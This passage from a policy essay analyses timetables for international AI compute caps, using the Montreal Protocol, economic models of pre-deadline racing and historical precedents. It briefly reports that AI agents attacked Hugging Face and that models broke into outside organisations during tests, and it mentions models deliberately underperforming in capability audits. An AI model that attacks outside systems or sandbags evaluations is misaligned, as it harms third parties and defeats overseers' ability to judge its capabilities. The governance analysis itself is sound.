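The comparison gives one banned level for each proposal and no dates for changing it. Al Ramiah and colleagues leave any changes to their expert panel.

The effect of the two 10^27 FLOP limits depends on when they are adopted. In 2025 they were above every training run with a public estimate, so adopting one then would have stopped further growth without requiring anyone to cut back. At the usual rate of growth, the largest runs would have passed that level within half a year of Grok 4, so adopting the same limit now would probably require cuts.

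Miotti and Aguirre also limit processing speed, to 10^19 and 10^20 operations per second respectively, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster running at Miotti's limit would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, and one at Aguirre's about four months. A speed limit restricts how much training anyone can do quickly only if it takes effect before the limit on total training.

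In a 2023 essay for *TIME*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that governments shut down the large training runs, cap training compute, and lower the cap over the following years to compensate for more efficient algorithms. If efficiency tripled each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 10^23 after two years. The Montreal schedule also lowered its CFC limits over time, but it did so in steps to give industry time, whereas Yudkowsky's cap would start at a level he considered safe and fall only to keep training runs within that level of safety.

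A compute cap that keeps falling to offset more efficient algorithms eventually reaches training runs too small for inspectors to find. Scher and colleagues propose to avoid this by banning research that makes algorithms more efficient, which they admit is controversial and normally a bad idea. The Montreal Protocol did not face this problem, because a tonne of CFC-12 does the same damage every year.

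### Plans that begin with a pause

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the strictest measure first. In August 2026 it published *How to pace the US frontier*, a post setting out four options, which it calls tentative, for the United States acting alone. Shortly before, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways of pacing AI development.

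The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models. Companies would have to use all their compute for inference (running existing models to answer requests) for outside customers. Any chips they could not use that way would sit idle. The group thinks the government could order this today with almost no preparation. Companies might still prepare training data to use once the pause ended, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

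A looser rule would replace the pause once auditors were in place. Companies might have to devote at least 70 percent of their compute to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Since auditors can't easily tell safety research from other research, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A firm that used this share to improve its products would therefore help its competitors too. The safety share could start at 5 percent and rise to 25 as auditors learned how to run the system, with increases tied to results rather than dates. The rule also sets no ceiling, so a company that doubled its compute could double its work on capabilities.

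As an alternative to those shares, the government could restrict which models companies use to automate their own research. The suggested rule would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This limit would move forward every day without further negotiation. A company could still train a larger model, but it would have to wait nine months before using that model to automate its research.

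The group's preferred option would cap the risk each company creates, as judged by outside assessors with access to its systems. It also needs the most preparation, because competent assessors have to exist first.

None of the four measures caps the size of a training run. They are ordered by how long each takes to set up, and the group would skip the full pause if catastrophic abilities still seemed far off. The group ties the start of aggressive pacing to AI's abilities instead of a date. It proposes starting roughly when companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Members' median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to begin in earnest now, but all favour a moderate trial.

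Under a trigger of this kind, developers would know that limits were coming but not when. They would have some influence over the date, because their own progress would activate the trigger. A company might then be tempted to hide how capable its models were. The group expects auditors to be able to catch models that deliberately underperform in tests.

The same group's international plan also starts with a pause. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, countries first declare their computing infrastructure and the whole world pauses new training runs, then countries negotiate at length. Semafor says the pause would last a couple of years. After that, companies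 in several countries would scale up slowly under supervision. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Axios that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so".

Plan A would raise its limit in stages, whereas the Montreal Protocol lowered one. Developers would gain little from rushing once the early pause began, although they could still rush while governments were negotiating it. Loosening the limit later would create a political problem that the Montreal Protocol did not have, since companies would press for each increase to come sooner.

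Plan A slows research on algorithms but lets computing hardware grow. One commenter on the announcement preferred to restrict the supply of chips heavily and let research continue. That would be closer to the Montreal quotas, and the commenter guessed that in many cases it would gain 15 to 30 years.

### What has to be ready before a limit binds

AI developers are in a better position than users of CFCs were in 1987, when many had no substitute. A chip used to train new models can run existing ones for customers instead, and all of these proposals allow that in some form, so a data centre barred from training can still earn money.

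Most of the sunk investment is in chips, which would keep much of their value as long as people wanted to use existing models, so it is less of an obstacle to a compute cap than it looks. A company that had to abandon a training run of Grok 4's size halfway through would lose perhaps a couple of hundred million dollars. Matching the capacity of the Colossus 2 site with H100s at their 2025 price would cost about $47 billion, although newer chips do the same work for less.

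Demand for the chips freed from training is uncertain. Semafor's columnist thinks current models could drive years of growth and that achieving the benefits will take more data centres. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of Plan A, also describe very fast economic growth during the slowdown. But if every developer switched its training chips to serving customers in the same week, prices would probably fall. Investors have paid for these data centres partly in the hope of much better models, and a cap would take away the revenue they expected from those models. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

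A notice period would do little to reduce such losses, though it would let companies finish current runs and cancel orders for chips they no longer needed. Companies don't need years to wear out old equipment, as refrigerator owners did, because AI chips have other uses and last only a few years.

Monitoring is harder to prepare. Before chips can move from training to serving customers under an international deal, each government must be able to confirm that the other side's chips have moved. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than serving customers does, so inspectors could swap the cables for slower ones and leave the chips running. They would have to do this at every large site and check that nobody swaps the cables back. Controls inside the chips would be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect good ones to take two to five years to develop. They hope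 that adding such controls to existing chips would take one or two years if authorities already knew where the chips were.

Until then, the draft relies on inspectors at the sites, and owners must switch off any chips whose use the inspectors can't determine. The AI Futures Project similarly thinks that one country could order its own companies to stop with little preparation, but that two rivals who had prepared nothing might each have to shut down most of their AI chips for a time. An immediate international cap is therefore feasible but could be very expensive, with the cost depending mainly on how much monitoring governments have set up beforehand.

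Governments can begin much of the preparation for a cap before setting its date. They can map data centres, train inspectors and test slower cables while AI training is still legal, and the AI Futures Project wants pilots of this kind now. Developers would notice and might take this as a sign that limits were coming, but a data centre survey is much weaker evidence of an approaching ban than a signed treaty with a deadline.

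An interim limit would reduce the cost but could complicate monitoring. Under a complete pause, inspectors would only have to establish whether a cluster is training at all. Under a freeze at 5×10^26 FLOP, they would have to add up the compute in each run and check that the developer had not reported one large run as several smaller ones. But a freeze would leave most training legal, so a mistake by inspectors would not force a whole data centre to close.

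### The company pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 give a little evidence of how quickly developers can stop. In August, after its AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its latest models' reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models practise tasks and get rewarded for success. According to its own account, *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. The same month, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its models broke into outside organisations during tests.

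In September, after another incident, OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, as well as evaluations and any use that involved tools, the Associated Press reported. It gave no date for resuming, which it said would depend on having additional safeguards.

These pauses show that a large developer can interrupt valuable training at short notice and survive, which weakens the claim that companies need years of warning for practical reasons. But the companies chose the pauses themselves and could end them at any time. The August pauses lasted only weeks and covered only part of the companies' training. Neither company had to prove to a foreign government that it had stopped, and providing that proof would take more preparation than any other part of an international cap.

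## How much racing each timetable allows

The size of the largest model a developer can train before a limit binds depends mostly on how many chips it has and how many days are left. It is harder to tell whether the developer would benefit from hurrying. A simple model of that choice gives part of the answer, and economists have studied a similar problem with fossil fuels, whose owners may sell faster when they expect a carbon tax.

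### Five timetables for one developer

The example below uses round numbers and is not a forecast. A developer owns 100,000 H100-equivalents, each doing 10^15 operations a second, the speed implied by the times that Scher and colleagues give for clusters to complete an illegal run. The cluster then does 8.64×10^24 FLOP a day. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply a little over half that speed per chip, so the example is somewhat favorable to the developer.

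The developer's largest run so far used 5×10^26 FLOP and would take this cluster 58 days. Governments want to lower the limit to 10^25 FLOP, which would take the cluster 28 hours. Developers learn the whole timetable on day 0 and obey it. Each limit covers runs in progress, so a developer has to finish training any model that exceeds a limit before that limit takes effect.

| Timetable | Limit on each run (FLOP) | Largest new run (FLOP) | Months in which runs above 10^25 are legal |
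|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate cap | 10^25 from day 0 | 10^25 | 0 |
| Two-year deadline | none until month 24, then 10^25 | 6.3×10^27 | 24 |
| Steps without a freeze | none until month 12, then 10^26; 2.5×10^25 from month 18; 10^25 from month 24 | 3.2×10^27 | 24 |
| Freeze, then steps | 5×10^26 from day 0, then the same steps | 5×10^26 | 24 |
| Freeze, then one cut | 5×10^26 from day 0, then 10^25 from month 12 | 5×10^26 | 12 |

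With a two-year deadline, the developer could spend all 730 days on one model and use almost 13 times as much compute as its previous record. Steps without a freeze halve that figure because the first limit arrives after one year instead of two. The later steps don't reduce it further, because the developer can train its largest model before they apply. If governments skipped the interim limits and imposed the final cap at month 12, the largest run would still be 3.2×10^27 FLOP, but training above the target would end a year sooner.

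Adding a freeze on day 0 reduces the largest run to about a sixth of what the steps alone allow. This reduction is the same whether several steps or a single cut follows the freeze. The later limits determine how long developers can keep training above the target. In either case, this developer could train six more record-size models in the first year. If steps follow, it could then train fifteen models of 10^26 FLOP by month 18 and 63 models of 2.5×10^25 FLOP by month 24. A single cut at month 12 would rule out all of these later models.

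On this arithmetic, interim steps look counterproductive, so the case for them has to be practical or political. Governments might accept a freeze followed by gradual cuts but refuse one followed by a fiftyfold cut, or inspectors might need the extra year before they can detect small runs.

### Getting the freeze right

A freeze has to come quickly to have this effect. Each day of delay gives the developer another 8.64×10^24 FLOP, so if the freeze came 90 days after the news, the largest run started after the news would be about 7.8×10^26 FLOP. With less than 58 days' notice, no such run could beat the developer's record, although the developer might already have a larger run under way.

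Colossus 2 has fifteen times as many chips as the developer in the example, so at the speed assumed here it could match the record in about four days. With a two-year deadline, it could complete a run of 9.5×10^28 FLOP. A freeze would still limit it to 5×10^26 FLOP, because that limit does not depend on how many chips a developer owns.

The treaty should also state the frozen level as a number. If it froze training at "the largest run to date", developers could raise the limit by finishing a larger run before the treaty took effect, which is the same problem as a baseline set in the future. Smaller developers could still catch up with the leader under a fixed limit, so the number of very large models could still grow.

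Exempting runs already under way would loosen every timetable. Under the freeze followed by one cut, the developer could finish one more model of record size almost two months after the cut. Under the two-year deadline, its last run would have no upper limit.

### Shorter runs and growing clusters

Developers are unlikely to train one model for two years. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days, and a developer who trained for much longer would be using outdated methods and chips by the end. If no run lasts more than 180 days, the two-year deadline and the steps without a freeze allow the same largest run, about 1.6×10^27 FLOP, because both leave at least 180 days before the first limit. The two-year deadline leaves time for four such runs, compared with two under the steps.

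The cluster may also grow. The table's last column shows the case where it grows steadily by a factor of 2.5 a year and a run can use new chips as they arrive.

| Timetable | Any length of run, fixed cluster | 180-day runs, fixed cluster | 180-day runs, growing cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year deadline | 6.3×10^27 | 1.6×10^27 | 7.8×10^27 |
| Steps without a freeze | 3.2×10^27 | 1.6×10^27 | 3.1×10^27 |
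| Either timetable with a freeze | 5×10^26 | 5×10^26 | 5×10^26 |

If the developer's cluster is growing, the date of the first limit matters again. The developer has 2.5 times as much compute in the 180 days before month 24 as in the 180 days before month 12, because it has more chips by then.

Little of this would count as racing, because ordinary growth of fivefold a year would take the developer's largest run to 2.5×10^27 FLOP after one year and 1.25×10^28 after two. The growing cluster could train a model with about a quarter more compute than that trend after one year, but with less after two.

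The quickest way for a developer to race is to train for longer. Extending a training run from 58 days to 180 roughly triples its size, which is equivalent to about eight and a half months of ordinary growth. A developer can do this with six months' notice, but only once. After that it needs more chips, and building a large data centre takes about two years, though it could get some chips sooner by renting them or taking them from customers. Six months' notice therefore already allows much of the possible racing, and most of the danger from a further six months would come from growth that would have happened anyway.

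### Does splitting the cut shrink the rush?

These figures show what developers could do, but a developer will rush only if it thinks doing so is worth the money. A simple model shows how steps might affect that choice. The total tightening, D, comes in n equal steps, and before each step a developer chooses how much effort, e, to put into training ahead of the limit. This effort is worth more when the coming step is large, so its benefit is b(D/n)e, where b measures how valuable early training is.

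Effort costs ce²/2. The square means that each extra unit costs more than the last, as when a firm first uses its spare chips and then has to take chips away from paying customers. There is also a fixed cost, F, for organising any rush at all, such as replanning the training schedule and moving staff. The firm's net gain from one step is therefore

b(D/n)e − ce²/2 − F.

The firm adds effort until another unit costs as much as it earns, which happens when ce = bD/n, so its best effort before each step is bD/(cn). With a single cut, n is 1 and the effort is bD/c. Dividing the cut into n steps reduces the peak effort to 1/n of that level, but the firm makes this effort n times, so the total is still bD/c.

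The fixed cost F can change this. At the firm's optimal effort, its net gain from a step is b²D²/(2cn²) − F. The firm stops racing once n exceeds bD/√(2cF), because the gain is then negative. The table uses the invented values D = 12, b = c = 1 and F = 2.

| Number of steps | Effort before each step | Total effort | Net gain per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 70 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 12 | 0.9 |
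| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this case the threshold is six steps, at which the firm would break even by racing. With seven, it would not race. Up to six, extra steps reduce only the peak and the firm's profit.

A real treaty probably wouldn't have enough steps. The threshold depends on the fixed cost, F, which may be small for companies that train large models all the time. If F were a hundred times smaller in the example, governments would need more than 60 steps to stop the racing. Developed countries faced three limits on CFCs, and governments seem unlikely to negotiate 60 for compute, though a cap that fell by a set percentage every month would come close.

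The model also omits legal limits on training. Under a freeze, a firm may want to train a larger AI system before the next cut, but without breaking the treaty it could only train more systems of the permitted size. The model is therefore most relevant before the first limit, when only cost restrains the firm. Even then, the number of later steps may matter less than the model suggests, because an oversized system remains useful after those steps, so a firm might make one large effort at the start instead of several small ones.

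### Rivals, discounting and unequal steps

The result that total effort stays the same assumes a firm with no competitors. If a company wants to be ahead of its rivals when a limit binds, even a small step gives it a reason to race. Suppose rivalry in the example adds a benefit of 1 per unit of effort at every step, whatever the step's size. A single cut now produces an effort of 13, three steps produce 5 each, or 15 in total, and seven steps produce 19 in total. Peak effort still falls as the number of steps grows, but total effort rises. The threshold also moves from six steps to twelve, and if the benefit from rivalry were above 2, no number of steps would stop the racing.

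Discounting can work in the other direction when a firm has to wait for the benefit of its effort. It has no effect if the firm pays and benefits at the same time. Much of the benefit may come late, because an oversized model is most valuable once the final cap stops others from training one. Suppose the whole benefit comes at month 24 and loses half its value for each year of waiting. With equal steps at months 12, 18 and 24, and ignoring the fixed cost, the efforts would be 2, 2.8 and 4. They total 8.8, compared with 12 for a single cut at month 24. The effect could be large because AI models become outdated quickly.

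If there is no fixed cost, making the steps unequal doesn't change total effort, but the largest step determines the peak. The example timetable cuts the limit to a fifth, then a quarter, then two fifths of its previous level. On a logarithmic scale, which measures proportional changes, the first cut makes up 41 percent of the tightening, so peak effort falls to 41 percent of its single-cut level, compared with a third if the steps were equal. In plain FLOP, the first cut makes up 82 percent, so the steps barely lower the peak. Proportions are probably the better measure, since developers usually need several times as much compute to get a noticeably better model.

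The model also treats D as fixed, although waiting makes it larger. On day 0, the target is 1/50 of the developer's largest run. After two years of ordinary growth, the same target would be 1/1,250 of the largest run, which makes the tightening about 1.8 times as large on the logarithmic scale. Because the incentive to race grows with the size of the tightening, a long notice period increases that incentive as well as giving developers more time to race.

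### The green paradox

Economists worked out much of this theory for climate policy. In *Public policies against global warming*, Hans-Werner Sinn (2008) argued that a gradually tightening policy could speed up warming, an effect he called the green paradox. He considered the choice facing owners of oil, coal and gas, who can extract the fuel now and invest the profit, or leave it in the ground and hope for a better price. Without taxes, an owner is indifferent when the expected price rise equals the interest on the profit.

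A constant tax on that profit, say 30 percent every year, gives owners no reason to sell in one year rather than another. Suppose the tax will rise from 30 to 40 percent next year and the interest rate is 5 percent. An owner who makes $100 of profit today keeps $70, which grows to $73.50 in a year. To keep as much by waiting, the owner would need a profit of $122.50 next year, compared with $105 if the tax stayed at 30 percent, so many would sell now. In Sinn's equations, owners facing a rising tax behave as if the interest rate had gone up.

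Extraction costs weaken the effect. When a government taxes the sale price, it also taxes the part of the price that covers costs, and owners can delay that part of the tax by waiting. Sinn shows that such a tax has no effect on timing if its rate grows each year by the discount rate multiplied by the share of costs in the price. He puts production costs for crude oil at about 15 percent of the price in 2006. With a discount rate of 5 percent, the neutral growth rate would be 0.75 percent a year, so a tax starting at 10 percent could rise only to about 10.08 percent in the second year without speeding up extraction.

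Sinn's argument relies heavily on the assumption that owners will eventually extract all their fuel, so a tax can change only when they extract it. *Unintended Detrimental Effects of Environmental Policy* (Van der Werf and Di Maria, 2011) reviews models in which extraction gets more expensive as the easy deposits run out and a clean alternative sets a ceiling on the price. In these models, any carbon tax leaves some fuel in the ground, and even one that grows slightly faster than the interest rate need not increase early emissions.

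They also distinguish a weak green paradox, in which early emissions rise, from a strong one, in which the total damage rises once future damage is discounted. The difference matters for compute caps as well, because a cap could do more good than harm even if developers race before it takes effect.

### Limits announced in advance

Sinn mainly discusses taxes that rise over time. *Absolute Abundance and Relative Scarcity* (Di Maria, Smulders and van der Werf, 2008; later journal version 2012) studies a policy closer to a compute cap, a limit on yearly emissions that a government announces in advance and imposes on a known date.

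Suppose fuel owners would sell 80, 40, 20 and 10 units over four periods, and the government announces a cap of 15 units per period after the first. Sales in the second and third periods fall from 60 units to 30. The owners still want to sell the other 30 units, so they divide them between the first and last periods. If they raise sales in both by the same proportion, first-period sales go from 80 to about 107. Di Maria and colleagues call this the abundance effect, because the cap leaves more fuel for the periods it does not restrict.

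The effect requires a gap between announcement and enforcement. If the limit takes effect immediately, owners can move the displaced sales only to later years. The limit also has to be tight enough to reduce sales for a while, and owners have to use up their whole stock eventually. Under those conditions, energy use in this model rises before the limit takes effect, whatever the exact values.

When there are two fuels, a coming limit on emissions can also change which one is burned first. Gas produces more energy than coal for the same emissions, so it becomes more valuable once emissions are limited. If gas is scarce enough, owners save all of it for the years under the limit and burn only coal beforehand. Emissions before the deadline then rise because people use more energy and get it from the dirtier fuel. If gas is plentiful, owners don't need to save it, so this shift to coal doesn't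 happen.

Smulders, Tsur and Zemel (2010), in *Announcing Climate Policy*, find that announcing a carbon tax can raise emissions before it begins, even if fuel is unlimited. In their model, households expect the tax to make energy more expensive and leave them poorer, and they save more to soften the fall in consumption. Their savings pay for machines and buildings that use energy, so the economy burns more fossil fuel until the tax begins.

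This result depends on how willing people are to shift consumption over time. If they are very willing, they may prefer to consume more now and less later. Smulders and colleagues require the share of income that comes from capital, multiplied by the intertemporal elasticity of substitution (a measure of that willingness), to be below one. The capital share is always below one, and estimates of the elasticity usually are too, so the condition is easy to meet. The main result also assumes that the economy still runs on fossil fuel when the tax begins.

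Smulders and colleagues also consider a tax whose start date is unknown, with a constant probability of beginning at any moment. Households still save more than they would without the threat. If the same holds for AI, governments could not prevent racing by keeping a compute cap's start date vague, or by tying it to a trigger as the AI Futures Project suggests.

### How far the theory applies to compute

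The abundance effect does not carry over well to compute. Oil left in the ground this year can be used next year, but an hour of idle chip time cannot be recovered. Nor can a developer move computation from 2029 to 2027. It can only buy chips sooner or use the ones it has differently.

A developer could also race without buying any chips, by using the ones it has differently, which resembles the ordering effect. Before a cap, it could put its chips into the large runs that will soon be illegal and postpone work that will stay legal, such as small experiments, until after the cap takes effect. It could not postpone serving its customers for long without losing them.

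The mechanism that Smulders and colleagues describe may be the closest match, with trained models in place of machines and buildings. A company that expects to lose the right to train large models has a reason to stockpile them first. Whether it would also build more data centres is less clear. It could use them to serve customers after the cap, but a ban on large training runs would remove one of the main reasons for owning so many chips.

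A freeze also differs from the taxes in these models because it makes the larger training run illegal, while a tax only changes how profitable it is for owners to sell early. If inspectors can enforce the freeze, it can prevent racing even when developers have a strong incentive to race.

Advance notice can also reduce the activity that a government plans to limit. Van der Werf and Di Maria describe a model by the economist Michael Hoel in which people who expect a higher carbon tax invest in clean energy early. When extraction is cheap, this lowers demand for fossil fuel before the higher tax takes effect. They also describe Eichner and Pethig's multi-country model, in which announcing a tighter limit in one country can lower early emissions elsewhere if people are reluctant to shift consumption over time and the limit is not too tight.

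CFC producers, who turned to substitutes early, seem to have behaved more like the investors in Hoel's model. AI developers could likewise prepare for a cap by moving staff and chips to products built on existing models. But they would usually still want better models to build those products on, whereas a company with a good substitute for CFC-12 had little reason to want more CFC-12.

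## Evidence from other limits announced in advance

CFC producers seem to have rushed very little before the 1989 freeze, but one treaty is weak evidence of what AI developers would do. Governments have also announced limits in advance on fishing, truck engines, nuclear tests, refrigerants, leaded petrol and power-station emissions. In some of these cases people probably hurried to beat the limit. In others they behaved much as before, or cut back early because the rules rewarded it.

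Sales and fishing go up and down for many reasons, so a rise before a deadline is by itself weak evidence that the deadline caused it. The better studies compare the activity with similar activity that the new rule did not affect. What happened after the deadline also matters, because if people only brought forward what they would have done later, activity should drop by about as much as it had risen, and the total may not change.

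### Fishing before a closure

On 1 January 2015, the Pacific island state of Kiribati banned all commercial fishing in the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, which is about the size of California. The ban took full effect that day, although weaker rules had protected a small part of the area since 2008.

McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *The blue paradox*, estimated how many hours vessels fished there each day from satellite data on their movements. They counted a notice period of sixteen months, starting on 1 September 2013, the date of the earliest mention of a full closure that they found through Google. They compared fishing there with fishing around Kiribati's other two island groups, 500 to 1,000 kilometres away, where boats catch mostly the same kinds of tuna.

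Fishing in the Phoenix Islands and in the comparison waters followed nearly the same trend until August 2013. It then rose in the Phoenix Islands, by 130 percent according to McDermott and colleagues, but not in the comparison waters. After the ban took effect, fishing in the Phoenix Islands fell almost to zero. McDermott and colleagues estimate that the extra fishing before the ban equaled the amount the ban prevented in its first eighteen months.

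If that is right, the rush delayed the benefit of the closure by a year and a half, and every later year was a gain. The damage would be worse if the extra fishing left too few fish for stocks to recover. McDermott and colleagues raise this possibility, but they measured hours of fishing and had no direct data on fish stocks.

Hanich, Rotjan and colleagues reject this explanation. They attribute the surge to a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, which they say increased fishing across several countries' waters and the high seas. McDermott and colleagues had already found that accounting for sea temperature did not change their result. But temperature is only a rough guide to where tuna go, and the comparison waters may have responded differently to the same El Niño. The 130 percent increase may therefore include a good deal of fishing unrelated to the ban.

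A rise in fishing before a closure can easily be mistaken for a rush to beat it. The United States closed a protected area in the Atlantic to longline tuna boats about two months after announcing the closure. Several boats fished there in those two months, although none had done so at that time of year in 2014 or 2015. *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening* finds that fishing rose just as much outside the boundary, because conditions across the region were good that autumn. Squid and mackerel boats did not rush, since the two months fell outside their main season.

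Some limits take effect when a condition is met instead of on a fixed date. McDermott and colleagues describe how landowners in North Carolina cleared forest to stop a protected woodpecker from settling there, because its arrival would have restricted how they could use the land. Under a compute cap triggered by AI's abilities, developers could likewise train their largest models before anyone established that the condition had been met.

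### Trucks bought before new engine standards

Truck emission standards apply to new vehicles, so a haulage firm can avoid the cost of a new standard by buying a truck shortly before the standard takes effect, which the industry calls a pre-buy. The practice resembles grandfathering in a compute cap because the older truck stays legal for as long as it runs.

The American truck emission standards for 2007 are the best-studied case. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) settled them in January 2001, which gave buyers six years' notice. Manufacturers had to meet the soot limit by a single deadline in 2007, while the nitrogen oxide limit phased in from that year. Most manufacturers did not adopt the technology for the full nitrogen oxide limit until 2010, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers’ Scare Tactic*.

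Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018), in *Anticipation and environmental regulation*, find that sales of heavy trucks spiked by about 31,000 just before the standards took effect and slumped by the same amount afterwards. Firms had six years' notice, but the spike came only at the end, presumably because buying a truck years early means paying for it years early.

An earlier deadline had a similar effect. EPA had moved its 2004 engine standards up to October 2002 for most manufacturers. Lam and Bausell (2007) studied monthly truck production in the United States and Canada from 1992 to 2003 and found that it rose by 20 to 23 percent in the six months before the new date. They caution that buyers may also have been responding to other uncertainties.

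Other estimates of the 2007 pre-buy range from nothing to more than 100,000 trucks. NADA, the American dealers' association, cites a survey that found 104,077 extra purchases in 2005 and 2006, followed by a fall of 149,272 in 2007 and 2008. The recession that began at the end of 2007 probably partly explains why the fall was larger. ERM (2022), a consultancy, compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks and generally found no support for a pre-buy before the 2004, 2007, 2010 or 2014 standards, though a few of its results were statistically significant. Truckinginfo's *Environmental Group Says No Evidence of Truck Prebuys* reported that three environmental groups commissioned the work and that an industry analyst called its conclusion nonsense. Because dealers want weaker standards and environmental groups want stricter ones, the academic estimate of a real but fairly small pre-buy seems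 the safest.

A pre-buy can add to pollution even if it leaves the number of trucks unchanged. A truck bought in December 2006 instead of January 2007 pollutes more than the later model would have, for its whole working life. An oversized AI model that a developer finishes a month before a cap would be a similar case.

NADA also describes a pre-buy in 2009, before the 2010 standards, which shows that people can rush to buy before a later step too. NADA says this pre-buy was less pronounced, but buyers had less money in 2009, so the smaller response does not show that splitting the standards into steps had reduced it. The 2007 standards set how clean a new truck had to be but did not limit how many trucks firms could buy, so firms could stock up again.

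### Nuclear tests before a limit on their size

The closest parallel to a per-run cap is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit began on 31 March 1976, according to the treaty text reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists. It had no intermediate levels, and the two countries had almost 21 months' notice, about as long as CFC producers had between the signing of the Montreal Protocol and the freeze.

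Like a per-run cap, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited the size of each nuclear test but not the number of tests, which it asked the United States and the Soviet Union only to keep "to a minimum". The limit was also high enough to check from a distance. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's fact sheet *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* (1976) said that both countries could tell explosions of this size from earthquakes with their own equipment.

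The United States kept testing above the limit until shortly before it took effect. The Department of Energy's public list of American tests includes several of 200 kilotons or more in the first three months of 1976, some of them in March. The timing suggests a rush to test before the limit, though laboratories may have planned some of these tests before the treaty. The laboratories' schedules would settle the question, but much of that planning was secret. The list also gives most yields only as wide ranges, so it is a poor basis for calculating how much larger the tests became.

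*On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (Timerbaev, 2007), a history by a Soviet diplomat, explains that both countries also had much less need for extremely high-yield tests than before, because they had moved to missiles carrying several warheads, each with its own target. AI developers still expect to benefit from larger training runs, so their incentive to use the notice period is probably stronger than theirs was.

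It is hard to say whether the late tests did any lasting harm. A warhead that worked at full yield in February 1976 could stay in the arsenal after March, much as a grandfathered model would stay in use. But both countries already had warheads far above 150 kilotons, which the treaty let them keep.

The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, but in 1976, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, each government separately announced that it intended to keep to the limit until ratification. The notice period therefore ended on the planned date.

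### Refrigerants before the European quotas

Europe's limits on HFCs, the gases that replaced CFCs and their immediate successors, provide the best evidence on phased limits, because the same companies faced several limits in a row. The European Union adopted the rules in April 2014 and the first quotas began in January 2015, so companies had about eight months' notice from adoption and more than two years' from the Commission's original proposal. The rules limit the amount of HFCs that producers and importers may place on the EU market each year, measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

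Sales had fallen steadily from 2010 to 2013, but in 2014 they reached 272 million tonnes, 61 percent more than the year before, according to the European Environment Agency's *Fluorinated greenhouse gases 2014* (2015). Bulk imports of HFCs rose by just over 90 percent. The agency thinks stockpiling is the most likely reason, because gas imported in 2014 did not count against any quota and companies could use or sell it later.

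The first quota, 183 million tonnes according to the trade publication Cooling Post, required no cut from 2013, when the agency's figures imply sales of about 169 million tonnes. Companies rushed to stock up anyway, presumably because they knew much deeper cuts would follow and HFCs keep well in storage. CFC output, by contrast, hardly rose above its earlier trend before the CFC freeze, which also required no immediate cut. A freeze at the start of a stepped schedule does not prevent a rush if companies learn the whole schedule beforehand and have time to act on it.

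New companies may also have enlarged the surge, because they would receive only small quotas and 2014 was their last chance to sell freely. The agency suspects that publicity about the quotas led some importers to report their trade for the first time, in which case part of the increase was in reporting rather than in trade.

The table shows nothing similar before the later cuts. The 2013 figures come from an older reporting system and are not fully comparable with the rest.

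| Year | Limit (share of baseline) | Reported sales of HFCs |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | none | about 169 million tonnes |
| 2014 | none | 272 million tonnes |
| 2015 | 100% | 8% below the limit |
| 2016 | 93% | 4% below |
| 2017 | 93% | 0.4% below |
| 2018 | 63% | 1% below |
| 2023 | 45% | 5% below |

The 2018 cut was the largest single step so far, and companies had known about it since 2014. The European Environment Agency's *Fluorinated greenhouse gases 2018* (2018) reports that they imported 16 percent more bulk HFCs by weight in 2017 than in 2016, and used almost all of the quota instead of leaving several percent unused. That several percent came to less than 10 million tonnes, compared with an increase of about 103 million in 2014. In 2023, the year before another cut, sales were again below the limit, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *EU on track with the HFC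 phase-down under the F-gas Regulation*.

Companies may still have wanted to stockpile. The quota in force made a large surge in sales illegal, and reported sales would not show illegal ones. *Doors Wide Open*, a report by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, found that 72 percent of the companies it surveyed had seen or been offered refrigerant in illegal cylinders. The group estimated that sales in 2018 exceeded the quota by 16.3 million tonnes, or 16 percent. The European Commission (2019) could not substantiate that estimate and found that customs records closely matched importers' reports. Even if the estimate was right, the excess was less than a sixth of the 2014 surge.

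Companies also stockpiled permission to sell. Air conditioners and other equipment imported already filled with HFCs came under the quotas only in 2017. In the two years before, some equipment importers collected authorisations from quota holders and saved them. At the end of 2017 this reserve still amounted to 30 percent of the next year's limit, and in 2024 it was more than five times that year's imports of such equipment, Refindustry reported. Saved authorisations can therefore weaken a schedule somewhat, even if nobody exceeds a limit or stockpiles goods.

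The 2014 stockpile probably raised the total amount of HFCs that Europe used under the quotas. The extra 103 million tonnes equalled almost seven months of the first quota. Imports fell by about 40 percent in 2015, according to Agence Europe's *Phasing out of F-gases continues in EU, says EEA*, but companies left only about 20 million tonnes of quota unused in 2015 and 2016 together, so most of the stockpile added to the total. The climate damage depends on how much of the gas eventually leaks. The European Environment Agency's *Hydrofluorocarbon phase-down in Europe* estimates that emissions of fluorinated gases peaked in 2014 and had fallen by more than a third by 2023. The stockpiling therefore did not stop the policy from working.

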